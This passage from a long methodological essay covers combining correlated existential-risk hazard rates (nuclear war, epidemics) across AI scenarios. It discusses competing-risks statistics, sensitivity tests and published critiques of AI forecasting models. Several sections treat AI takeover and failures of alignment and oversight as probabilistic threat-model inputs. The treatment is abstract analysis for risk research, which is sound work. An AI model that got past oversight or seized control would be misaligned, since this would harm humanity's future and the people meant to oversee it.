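| Relations hold | 75% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Relations break down | 25% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Average | | 0.4% | 0.6% |

Both catastrophes now happen in 0.27% of races, 1.75 times as many as under independence. The chance of at least one falls slightly, from 7.85% to 7.73%, because the catastrophes overlap more. A shared cause matters less here than in a reactor, which is in danger when both generators fail, because one catastrophe may be enough to ruin the future.

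It does matter for choosing programmes. Diplomacy that halved the chance of a breakdown would lower the nuclear risk in the race from 3.2% to 2.4% and the epidemic risk from 4.8% to 3.6%. A funder with separate nuclear and biological budgets might credit the diplomacy with only one of these reductions.

The AI scenario is itself a shared cause of war and epidemic, but a weak one in this model. Averaged over all three scenarios, the two coincide only 5% more often than they would if they were independent, because the delay scenario has lower hazard rates but lasts more years, and these differences partly offset each other.

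### How Ord combines overlapping risks

*Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of reading notes on Ord's book, reports that he expects some positive correlation between most pairs of risks. He recommends first assuming that the risks are independent, then checking how the conclusions change under full correlation and full anti-correlation.

In the three-scenario model with the peaceful delay and a severity factor of 1, the combined value-weighted risk from war and epidemics is 6.55% if the two hazards are independent within each scenario. It is 3.67% if they overlap as much as possible and 6.70% if they never coincide. Positive correlation could therefore lower the total a lot, but a shared cause as strong as the one in the table changes it very little.

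Correlation also affects what a funder gains by removing one risk. The chance of surviving several independent risks is the product of the separate survival chances, so preventing a war is worth less if something else is likely to destroy the same future. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths give an extreme example in which humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because the overall chance of survival becomes 3.6% rather than 3.2%. When they asked people to divide a budget between several such risks, most spread the money too evenly.

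Elga accepts that the effect is modest when each risk is below 10%. If the hazards are independent and both would be existential, the chance of an earlier or later epidemic reduces the value of preventing a war by 4.8% in the race and by 12% where relations have broken down. Both reductions are smaller than the 30% and 50% errors from pooling.

Ord treats great-power war as a *risk factor*, something that raises existential risk without necessarily being an existential catastrophe itself. He measures a risk factor by how much total existential risk would fall without it. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he guesses that removing the threat of great-power war would eliminate about a tenth of existential risk this century. He puts the total at about one in six, so the reduction would be more than a percentage point, much larger than his estimate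 of the direct existential risk from nuclear war.

As Ord points out, these contributions need not add up to the total, because they overlap. Multiplying rates by years gives the race scenario 8.0 percentage points of risk from war and epidemics together. Removing nuclear war would cut this by 3.2 points, removing epidemics by 4.8, and preventing any breakdown in relations by 4.0, because both hazards would drop to their lower rates. These reductions sum to 12.0 points, 50% more than the total risk. Each figure is correct for one change made alone, but a funder who both prevented the breakdown and removed nuclear war would cut the risk by 5.6 points, not 7.2.

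Critics disagree about how well Ord combines risks. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* objects that *The Precipice* quantifies "quasi-independent hazards" and so encourages people to study each one separately. *A critique of The Precipice*, written by four readers who spent seven weeks on the chapter, praises its mathematics for combining risks but finds it unclear how its ways of ranking them fit together. They can both be right, because even a sound formula for combining risks needs correlations that must be estimated separately.

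Ord prefers to compare hazards by their contribution to total risk. EA Forum's *Total existential risk* notes that this assumes every catastrophe destroys about the same amount of value. Ord recognises an exception that matters for AI, which is that some risks may be more likely in worlds with high potential. In the first nuclear case, the total risk of war across all scenarios is 3.53%, but 0.50 points of that fall in takeover worlds, so the value-weighted risk, which excludes those worlds, is 3.03%.

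### Knock-on effects

One catastrophe can also cause or worsen another. A nuclear war might triple the biological hazard rate for years by destroying hospitals and driving people into camps. Most nuclear wars in the model do not ruin humanity's prospects, so a later epidemic could still do so.

In the race, a war would leave an average of four years of the window. Tripling the epidemic rate in those years would raise the chance of an epidemic during them from 2.4% to 7.2%. But a war happens in only 3.2% of races, so this adds 0.15 percentage points to the epidemic risk in the race. In the delay, it adds 0.25 points. The value-weighted biological risk rises from 3.67% to 3.82%.

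Ord makes the same point about "double catastrophes" in the 80,000 Hours interview. If two independent events each have a one in 100 chance, the chance of both is one in 10,000, so for an argument that depends on both, they must be strongly correlated. He doubts that extreme climate change could add much risk by multiplying the risk from natural pandemics, because he puts that risk at only about one in 10,000 per century to begin with.

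Ordinary stresses that worsen a large risk matter much more. Ord suggests that moderate climate change might strain governments enough to raise the risks from AI and engineered pandemics by about a tenth. With his estimates of 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, that would add more than one percentage point to the combined risk. He guesses that climate change's total contribution as a risk factor is a bit lower, at 0.1% to 1%, and says researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk would put it higher. A modeller looking for important knock-on effects should therefore start with the largest risks and ask which likely events would worsen them.

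Some damage does not come from a single event. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) argues that smaller AI-driven disruptions can accumulate and interact, gradually weakening democratic institutions, markets and social trust. A modeller can include this by letting the severity factor rise during the window. Suppose it climbs steadily from 2% to 8%, so its average is still 5%. If half the nuclear risk falls in the last fifth of the window, in line with the argument about preventive war, the average severity weighted by nuclear risk is 5.9%. The risk of permanent ruin is then nearly a fifth higher than multiplying the separate averages would give.

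### When a war changes the AI scenario

A nuclear war would delay advanced AI, and the survivors might build it under different leaders and in a different political order. The severity factor leaves out this political change, because it assumes that a world on course for a good future returns to that course unless the war permanently ruins it.

A simple correction is to let w be the chance that the world gets a good future after a nuclear war, whatever scenario it was in before. A war in a race or delay then costs 1 − w, because the future would have been worth 1. A war in a takeover scenario gains w, because it interrupts the takeover and gives humanity another chance. With the first set of nuclear rates,

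expected loss from war = 3.03% × (1 − w) − 0.50% × w

| Chance of a good future after a war (w) | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.91% |
| 75% | 0.38% |
| 90% | −0.15% |

In the model, a world without a war has a 75% chance of a good future. If a war's only effect is that the AI scenario is drawn again at the same odds, the expected loss is 0.38%, nearly four times the 0.099% that came from the severity factors. The loss arises because most wars in the model happen in worlds that would otherwise have had a good future, and the redraw lowers their chance of one from 100% to 75%.

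If w is above about 86%, the loss becomes negative, which would mean that nuclear war improves humanity's long-run prospects on average by interrupting takeovers. This is a poor reason to neglect nuclear risk, because the measure ignores the millions of people a war would kill, and a w that high would require the survivors to manage AI better than the world would have managed it in peace. The calculation still shows that the value of preventing war can depend more on w, which nobody has estimated well, than on the yearly rate.

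A war can also prolong exposure to the other hazards. If a war in the fourth year of the race set AI back by 15 years, the survivors would face another 15 years of biological risk. At 0.6% a year, this adds 9 percentage points to their chance of an epidemic. Tripling the biological rate for the four remaining years would have added only 4.8 points.

The same goes for programmes that affect AI development. With the severity factors included, a programme that cuts the nuclear rate by a tenth in every scenario raises the probability of a good future by about 0.01 percentage points. If it also shifted 0.1 percentage points of probability from takeover to delay, perhaps because governments that trusted each other on missiles could agree on AI inspections, the shift would add ten times as much as preventing wars.

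### "If no catastrophe comes first"

The model's scenario probabilities and windows describe what would happen if no other catastrophe came first. The forum post *Don’t Condition on no Catastrophes* explains why it is easy to ask forecasters for the wrong number here.

Its example is Alice, who would expect AGI within the next 100 years, with every date equally likely, if nothing else could go wrong. She would say the same about an extinction-level nuclear war if AGI were impossible, and she considers the two dates independent. Whichever event comes first prevents the other.

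Ignoring war, Alice's median date for AGI is 50 years away. But suppose someone asks for her median date "conditional on no nuclear war happening first". That restricts the question to worlds where AGI beats the war, and early AGI is more likely to do so. The chance that AGI has arrived by a fraction t of the century is then 1 − (1 − t)², which reaches one half at about 29 years. (The post gives 33 years, which is the mean.)

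The post proposes a procedure that gives 50 years. It starts by drawing a possible future. If that future ends in a nuclear war in year 40, the procedure draws again from the futures that reach year 40 with neither AGI nor a catastrophe, and continues from there until a future ends in AGI. Ordinary conditioning would instead discard the war and draw again from all possible futures, including those with AGI in year 10.

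One commenter illustrates the problem using the date of the first human landing on another planet, which an economic disaster could delay. The worse the disaster, the later the expected date, until the disaster is bad enough to count as a catastrophe. A forecaster who conditions on no catastrophe then excludes those scenarios, and the expected date jumps earlier.

The effect is smaller in the three-scenario model because catastrophes are much less likely than in Alice's case. Suppose the hostile delay's 25 years is an average over lengths from zero to 50 years, all equally likely, and the combined nuclear and biological rate is 0.7% a year. Among worlds that avoid both catastrophes, the average length is about 23.5 years, the probability of the hostile delay falls from 35% to about 32%, and the probability of takeover rises from 25% to about 26.5%. A modeller who used these numbers and then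 applied the hazard rates would count the same catastrophes twice.

Another commenter raises a harder problem. Alice's two dates are independent except that one event prevents the other. If political developments affect both, it is no longer clear whether a world with the wars removed should be peaceful, or equally hostile but somehow without war. A third commenter gives military conflict as an example of such a link. It raises nuclear risk, and it also drove early computing, since the ENIAC was built for artillery tables and nuclear weapon simulations. Asking forecasters separately about each scenario helps, because the description can specify how hostile the world is.

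### What a record of first disasters cannot reveal

Statisticians have studied a version of the problem of measuring dependence between hazards from data, under the name *competing risks*. In their version, several causes could end a life or break a machine, and an observer sees only which one occurred first and when.

In *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, Tsiatis (1975) proved a limit on what we can learn from such data. *Crude* probabilities describe what happens when all the causes are present, such as the chance that an animal reaches a given age and then dies of heart disease. *Net* probabilities describe what would happen if only one cause existed. A funder often wants a net probability, such as the risk of an epidemic if nuclear war were impossible.

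Tsiatis showed that for any set of crude probabilities, some model with fully independent causes reproduces them exactly. Researchers therefore cannot tell dependence from independence, even with a perfect record of which cause struck first. If a model that assumes independence fits the data well, the fit is no evidence for the assumption.

The mistake can be large. In Tsiatis's example, the chance of avoiding both of two causes, the first until time t₁ and the second until time t₂, is

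exp(−0.1t₁ − 0.2t₂ − δt₁t₂)

where δ sets the strength of the dependence. If only the first cause existed, the chance of surviving to time 5 would be exp(−0.5), or 61%. An analyst with perfect data who assumed independence would get 47% if δ is 0.02 and 17% if δ is 0.1. Both versions of the independent model would fit the data exactly.

Bedford and Meilijson, in *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, describe the same problem for a machine with two ways of failing. They credit Peterson with bounds on what the data allow. In the race scenario, suppose someone observed thousands of races and found that war came first in 3.1% of them and an epidemic came first in 4.7%. If nuclear war were impossible, anywhere from none to all of the worlds that had a war might have had an epidemic instead, so the bounds on the epidemic risk without war would be 4.7%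 and 7.8%.

*The identifiability of the competing risks model* (Heckman and Honoré, 1989) establishes conditions under which data on the circumstances of each case make the dependence between risks measurable. Measured differences in great-power tension could, in principle, serve as such data. Tsiatis's result also applies only when the first event ends the record. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people does not end the record, so historians could still observe a war that followed.

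The lack of data is a bigger obstacle in practice, but even a much longer record would leave the dependence between hazards uncertain for catastrophes that end the record. Tsiatis concluded that researchers need to study the biological circumstances that connect the causes of death. The equivalent for AI scenarios is to model what drives the hazards.

### Counting a shared driver once

A modeller who adds a driver such as great-power tension can easily count it twice. The race's nuclear rate of 0.4% already includes the risk from breakdowns in relations, just as the experts' nuclear forecast included the risk from an invasion of Taiwan. If the modeller multiplies the rate by 2.5, to 1%, in the quarter of races with a breakdown, the rate has to fall to 0.2% in the rest. Otherwise the average rises to 0.55%, which is 38% too high.

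The same problem can arise when combining published estimates. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* notes that it is unclear what Ord's 1 in 10 for unaligned AI covers. It might include the risk from AI that destabilises nuclear strategy without trying to seize power. If so, a modeller who uses this figure and also raises the nuclear rate because of AI will count some of the same catastrophes twice. Otherwise, a modeller who leaves the nuclear rate unchanged will omit the catastrophes that AI causes in this way.

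Statistics alone can't settle which hazard a catastrophe should be counted under. As *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors* observes, if a war makes an existential pandemic more likely, then learning that the pandemic happened also raises the probability that the war occurred. An event can also be both a risk and a risk factor. The modeller therefore has to pick a convention, such as assigning every chain of disasters to the event that started it. An epidemic caused by a nuclear war then counts towards the war's severity factor, and the biological rate covers only epidemics that would have happened anyway. If the experts who supplied the severity factor already accounted for post-war epidemics, the modeller should not add them again.

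Adding separate estimates of two measures' benefits can overstate their combined effect. Diplomacy that halves the chance of a breakdown in relations lowers the nuclear risk in the race scenario by 0.8 percentage points. A separate programme that cuts the nuclear rate by a tenth lowers it by 0.32 points on its own, but by only 0.24 points if the diplomacy has already succeeded, because less risk remains. To value the two together, the modeller should change both inputs and run the model again. This gives a combined reduction of 1.04 points, whereas adding the separate estimates gives 1.12.

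## Testing a model and answering the objections to it

A reviewer can test a finished model without knowing whether its hazard rates are correct. The five tests below check whether the rates are consistent with each other, whether the calculation uses them properly, and whether the decision depends on them. The numerical checks use the three-scenario nuclear model, with a race (40% likely, 8 years at 0.4% a year), a peaceful delay (35%, 25 years at 0.2%) and a takeover (25%, 5 years at 0.4%). The model's value-weighted risk was 3.03%.

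### Recover the overall hazard

The scenario rates, weighted by the scenario probabilities, should average back to the forecast they came from. Here they average 0.33% a year.

Suppose a modeller takes a nuclear hazard rate of 0.33% from an expert survey, raises it by half in the race and takeover scenarios, and leaves it unchanged in the delay scenario. The average across scenarios is now 0.44%, a third higher than the survey's figure. This unintentionally implies that the experts underestimated nuclear risk. Dividing every rate by 1.325 restores the survey's average and keeps the ratios between scenarios.

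The period an estimate covers also has to match the period of exposure in the model. The nuclear experts' 5% by 2045 is 0.24% a year when spread over 21 years. But with this model's windows, the average world is exposed for only about 12 years before 2045. Any experts who expected AI to end the danger must have spread their 5% over those 12 years, at about 0.42% a year. Most of the experts probably weren't thinking about AI timelines, so 0.24% is defensible, but the modeller should say which interpretation the model uses.

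### Vary each rate with the overall hazard fixed

Most sensitivity analyses change one input at a time. Raising only the race rate, from 0.4% to 0.6%, increases the value-weighted risk from 3.03% to 3.67%. But it also raises the overall hazard to 0.41%, so it mixes the claim that races are unusually dangerous with the claim that the whole world is more dangerous than the survey suggested.

To isolate the claim about races, the reviewer lowers the other rates in proportion until the average is 0.33% again. The delay rate drops to 0.11% and the takeover rate to 0.21%, and the value-weighted risk falls to 2.85%. The direction changes because the delay lasts three times as long as the race, so cutting its rate matters more. A model fails this test if it identifies its "most important inputs" only by changing them one at a time.

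More elaborate methods can fail in the same way. Sobol' indices, a standard tool, divide the variance of a result among its inputs, assuming the inputs are independent. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) warns that the indices can overstate or understate an input's importance when inputs are correlated. It recommends Shapley values, a method from game theory whose shares always add up to the total variance. *Global sensitivity analysis in probabilistic graphical models* (2021) found that deleting the links between inputs in a simulated network made some important inputs look negligible. Hazard rates with a fixed average are also linked, because one can rise only if another falls.

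### Reverse the correlation between hazard and value

The takeover worlds in the model have a rate of 0.40%, and the worlds with good futures average 0.31%. The reviewer reverses this gap while keeping its size and the overall average the same, which gives 0.26% in takeover worlds and 0.35% in good ones. The value-weighted risk rises by about 15%, to 3.49%.

If the result doesn't change at all, the model has averaged hazard and value separately before multiplying them, so it still makes the pooling error despite having separate rates. If the result changes enough to alter the recommendation, the recommendation depends on a correlation whose direction nobody has measured.

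A reviewer with no opinion about the correlation can still calculate bounds on the risk. In this model, an overall rate of 0.33% is compatible with a value-weighted risk of zero, if all the danger is in takeover worlds, or of 8.25%, if it is all in the delay. Neither extreme is believable, but a pooled rate alone can't rule them out. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling Dempster-Shafer theory and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2015) summarises methods for risk assessments in which the dependence between variables is partly or wholly unknown.

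### Merge or split the scenarios

Splitting the delay into two identical scenarios of 17.5% each should leave the answer at 3.03%. A spreadsheet that averages its rows without weighting them fails this test, because the pooled rate drops from 0.33% to 0.30% when the delay takes up two rows.

Forecasters' biases are harder to correct than errors in a spreadsheet. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people's probabilities are biased towards equal shares for each listed event. They suggest people start from equal shares and adjust too little. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* mostly reproduced an earlier set of experiments on the same bias, but the effects were weaker and some items showed no consistent support.

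Suppose a panel gives the delay a 35% probability when it is one of three scenarios. If the modeller lists three kinds of delay separately, there are five scenarios, and equal shares would give the delays 60% in total. A panel that moved halfway from 35% to 60% would say 47.5%. If the probabilities of the race and takeover shrink in proportion, the value-weighted risk becomes 3.41%, although nobody has learned anything about AI or nuclear weapons. The modeller can give each list to half the panel and report both answers.

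### Find the multiplier at which the decision changes

Suppose a funder will pay for a programme that cuts the nuclear rate by a tenth only if the programme removes at least 0.35 percentage points of value-weighted risk. The funder would pay if it used the pooled model, which gives a reduction of 0.39 points, but not if it used separate rates, which give 0.30. With the overall hazard fixed at 0.33%, the decision changes when the yearly rate in the race and takeover scenarios reaches about 1.4 times the rate in the delay scenario.

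By the central nuclear estimates given earlier, a race is about 1.8 times as dangerous per year as a delay under a verified agreement, but less dangerous than a delay caused by war or economic disruption. The break-even ratio of 1.4 is therefore well inside the plausible range, and the evidence doesn't settle which side of it the true ratio is on. Any report that recommends for or against the programme should say so. If the break-even ratio had been 10, the funder wouldn't have needed to worry about separate rates.

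### When structure matters more than the numbers

All five tests check for errors in how a model combines its numbers, which reviewers tend to examine less than the numbers themselves. A modeller from health economics made this criticism of AI risk research in an entry for an essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, and tried to show the consequences of this neglect.

The essay started from Joe Carlsmith's model, which multiplies the probabilities of a series of steps leading to a catastrophe from power-seeking AI. That model leaves out the order in which events happen, so the modeller rebuilt it as a race between three outcomes: an AI catastrophe, an unrelated catastrophe such as nuclear war, and a solution to AI safety. Whichever came first prevented the others. The modeller ran the race thousands of times, drawing the dates from a 2022 survey of people concerned about AI risk,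 and kept the step probabilities fixed so that only the structure changed.

The probability of catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%. In the survey, the median date for an AI catastrophe was 2054 to 2057 and the median date for a safety solution was 2060, so a model that used only medians would have the solution arrive a few years after the catastrophe. But about a fifth of respondents expected the solution first. The medians leave out those cases, much as a pooled hazard rate leaves out the differences between scenarios.

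Part of the risk missing from the new model moved to other catastrophes, so humanity isn't a third safer overall. The modeller also admits that the survey had design flaws and that safety may not arrive as a single event. A change of a third is also small compared with the disagreement over the inputs. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers from 1,321 AI researchers ran from 0% to 70%. The essay's result is still a good reason to question the model's structure before spending months refining one probability by a tenth.

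In the timeline model behind *AI 2027*, structure could matter far more than the value of a parameter. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the pseudonymous physicist titotal examined a curve that the forecasters gave roughly 40% of the weight. On this curve, the length of task that AI can complete first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many such doublings take only 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months in total, so the curve predicts superhuman coders before the end of 2029 even if AI can at first do only tasks that take a nanosecond. Better measurements of AI's starting ability could hardly have changed that forecast, but a different curve could have changed it a lot.

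### Layers that fail together

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), estimate the chance that AI destroys humanity by listing four layers of protection. Technical barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If both of those fail, AI systems might have goals that lead them to leave people alone (*alignment*), or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones (*oversight*). Each layer matters only if the earlier ones have failed, so the model multiplies four conditional chances of failure. The chance of destruction is 66% if each layer has a 10% chance of working, 6.25% if each has a 50% chance, and 0.01% if each has a 90% chance.

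In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) argues that 50% is the wrong starting guess for oversight. Some of the best ways to oversee powerful AI would use other AI systems, and would work only if those systems were aligned. If these methods made up half of oversight's chance of success, a failure of alignment would cut that chance from 50% to 25% and raise the chance of destruction to 9.4%. That is a 50% increase, though Grossi's text calls it 33%. Also removing the oversight methods that depend on a successful ban raises the chance of destruction to 10.4%.

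The multiplication is valid provided that each probability is conditional on the earlier failures. It goes wrong when someone estimates the chance of oversight in general at 50% and enters that figure where the model needs the chance of oversight in a world where alignment has already failed. A modeller makes the same mistake by taking a nuclear rate from a general survey and entering it in the takeover column.

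Grossi's own figures depend on assigning equal probability to each option in the absence of better information, which Grossi acknowledges is controversial. They also depend on how many layers the survival stories are divided into. Adding a single layer for survival stories that nobody has thought of, again at 50%, halves the original 6.25% to 3.1%. If that layer contains four separate stories, each at 50%, the figure is 0.4%. Grossi concludes that there may be no sensible number or range for such a layer.

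Cappelen and colleagues also leave out the chance that something other than AI destroys humanity first, and suggest that readers include it as an exercise. The rebuilt Carlsmith model shows that including it can matter.

### The objection that separate rates multiply guesses

Reporting a value-weighted risk of 3.03% based on an assumed 25% chance of takeover suggests far more precise knowledge than anyone has. Researchers' estimates of AI risk range from 0% to 70%, so the second decimal place is useful only for checking the arithmetic.

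Using a pooled rate still involves a guess about how the scenarios differ, and a very precise one, because it sets every multiplier to exactly 1. An uncertain multiplier also adds little to the uncertainty of a scenario's rate. If the overall rate could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction and the multiplier by a factor of 1.5, and the two errors are independent, the combined rate could be wrong by a factor of about 5.3.

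False precision does more harm when a funder compares scenarios, because an error in the overall hazard rate cancels out but an error in a scenario's multiplier does not. A claim that a programme is worth 1.8 times as much in one scenario as in another should include a range around the 1.8.

The dispute over *AI 2027* included a more general version of this objection. titotal declined to offer a rival forecast, arguing that precise yearly predictions would only reinforce overconfidence. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* replies that people have to make decisions that depend on AI timelines, and that intuition plus a model is better than intuition alone. That seems right as long as readers treat the output as one piece of evidence. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research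 organisation RAND, similarly recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios, not as point estimates to optimise around.

### Choosing a correlation to suit the conclusion

The strongest objection is that letting hazard rates differ between scenarios gives the modeller too much freedom. Even with the overall hazard fixed at 0.33%, a modeller can get a value-weighted risk of 2.6% by making the race and takeover scenarios three times as dangerous per year as the delay, or 5.1% by making them half as dangerous. A modeller who wants to fund nuclear work could choose the rates that give the higher risk and find a respectable argument for them. Pooling the rates removes this freedom, but it fixes the risk at 3.9%, which happens to favour nuclear work in this case.

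It helps to give the choices to different people. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose that one group write detailed stories of AI catastrophes and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate their probabilities and costs. They cite an American terrorism insurance programme in which insurers estimate their losses from a specific scenario, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta.

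One team could write the race, delay and takeover scenarios for a hazard model, and forecasters who don't know which programme is under review could supply the rates. The modeller should publish those rates before calculating the programme's value. These steps won't remove a bias that everyone shares, and they can't help with catastrophes that nobody has imagined, which Carpenter and colleagues consider the central difficulty in assessing AI risk.

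### Is a simple model easier to criticise?

Usually it is, but the *AI 2027* model suggests that openness matters at least as much. The model had only about 300 lines of code, yet titotal had to derive the equation for its curve because the written description contained almost no equations. The 10% speed-up was one of the most influential inputs, and the simulation included no uncertainty about it. But the code was public, and the forecasters paid titotal and another critic $500 each for finding mistakes. Corrections and improvements, mostly prompted by the two critics, moved one forecaster's median date for superhuman coders from August 2027 to November 2029. The forecasters rejected most of titotal's other criticisms and still defend the shape of the curve.

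The independence assumption is hard to notice in a pooled model because, unlike the 0.5%, it doesn't appear as a number that critics can dispute. Using separate rates for each scenario makes it visible. Modellers can keep most of the benefit of simplicity by including a switch that sets every multiplier to 1, so that critics can see how much of the result comes from the differences between scenarios.

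### The objection that AI work matters more anyway

Some people accept every correction but still think the corrections make no difference, because work on AI itself is so much more important. One reader raised this objection with a team of researchers who had argued that short AI timelines don't make work in other areas useless. The reader agreed that much of that work keeps its value, but thought AI projects would almost always outweigh it, and doubted that AI would make many other projects look substantially better than before.

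The researchers replied that AI can raise the value of some projects, such as making it harder to buy the ingredients for biological weapons. At present this may be a good but not great bet, because few people know how to make such weapons. If AI supplied the knowledge, controlling the ingredients would be worth much more. Active Site's trial with novices suggests that AI had not removed that obstacle by mid-2025, so the example is still conditional. But it shows why a funder shouldn't apply the same discount to every project outside AI.

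The reply doesn't refute the objection, because pooling caused errors of only 30% and 50% in the worked model, and correcting errors of that size won't change the choice between two programmes if one is ten times as good as the other. Separate rates are mainly useful to funders who have already decided to spend some of their money on nuclear or biological risk, and to those who think that work and AI work are similarly valuable.

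### When to pool and what to disclose

A pooled rate with a stated range is better for a quick first estimate, when nobody can defend even the direction of the multipliers, or when the break-even multiplier is far outside the plausible range. The range should cover possible differences between scenarios as well as uncertainty in the overall rate. In the worked model, the estimate could read "3.9%, or between 2.6% and 5.1% if a race is between three times and half as dangerous per year as a delay, before allowing for error in the overall rate".

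Whichever rate the modeller uses, a report should disclose:

- the overall hazard rate, its source and the years it covers
- the definition, probability and exposure window of each scenario, assuming that no other catastrophe comes first
- each scenario's hazard rate, the reason for it, and who chose it
- which other rates change when one rate changes and the overall hazard stays fixed
- the result with every multiplier set to 1, and with the correlation between hazard and value reversed
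- the multiplier at which the recommendation changes
- the code or spreadsheet

A model should also specify whether each input is a mean or a median, and it should use means to calculate expected values. The 1,321 AI researchers' median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, so this choice alone could triple a model's probability of takeover.

A modeller who has simulated the uncertainty should show readers the whole distribution. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for nine kinds of cyberattack at three levels of AI capability. The distributions generally get wider as AI becomes more capable. The paper also reports how much each of four risk factors contributes to the uncertainty, and finds that none accounts for most of it.

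Sarma and colleagues add that decision-makers should state in advance what evidence would make them reassess. For a hazard model, that evidence could be a laboratory trial in which a quarter of novices succeed with AI's help, or a signed agreement with inspections. The report should name the rates each event would change and estimate roughly by how much.
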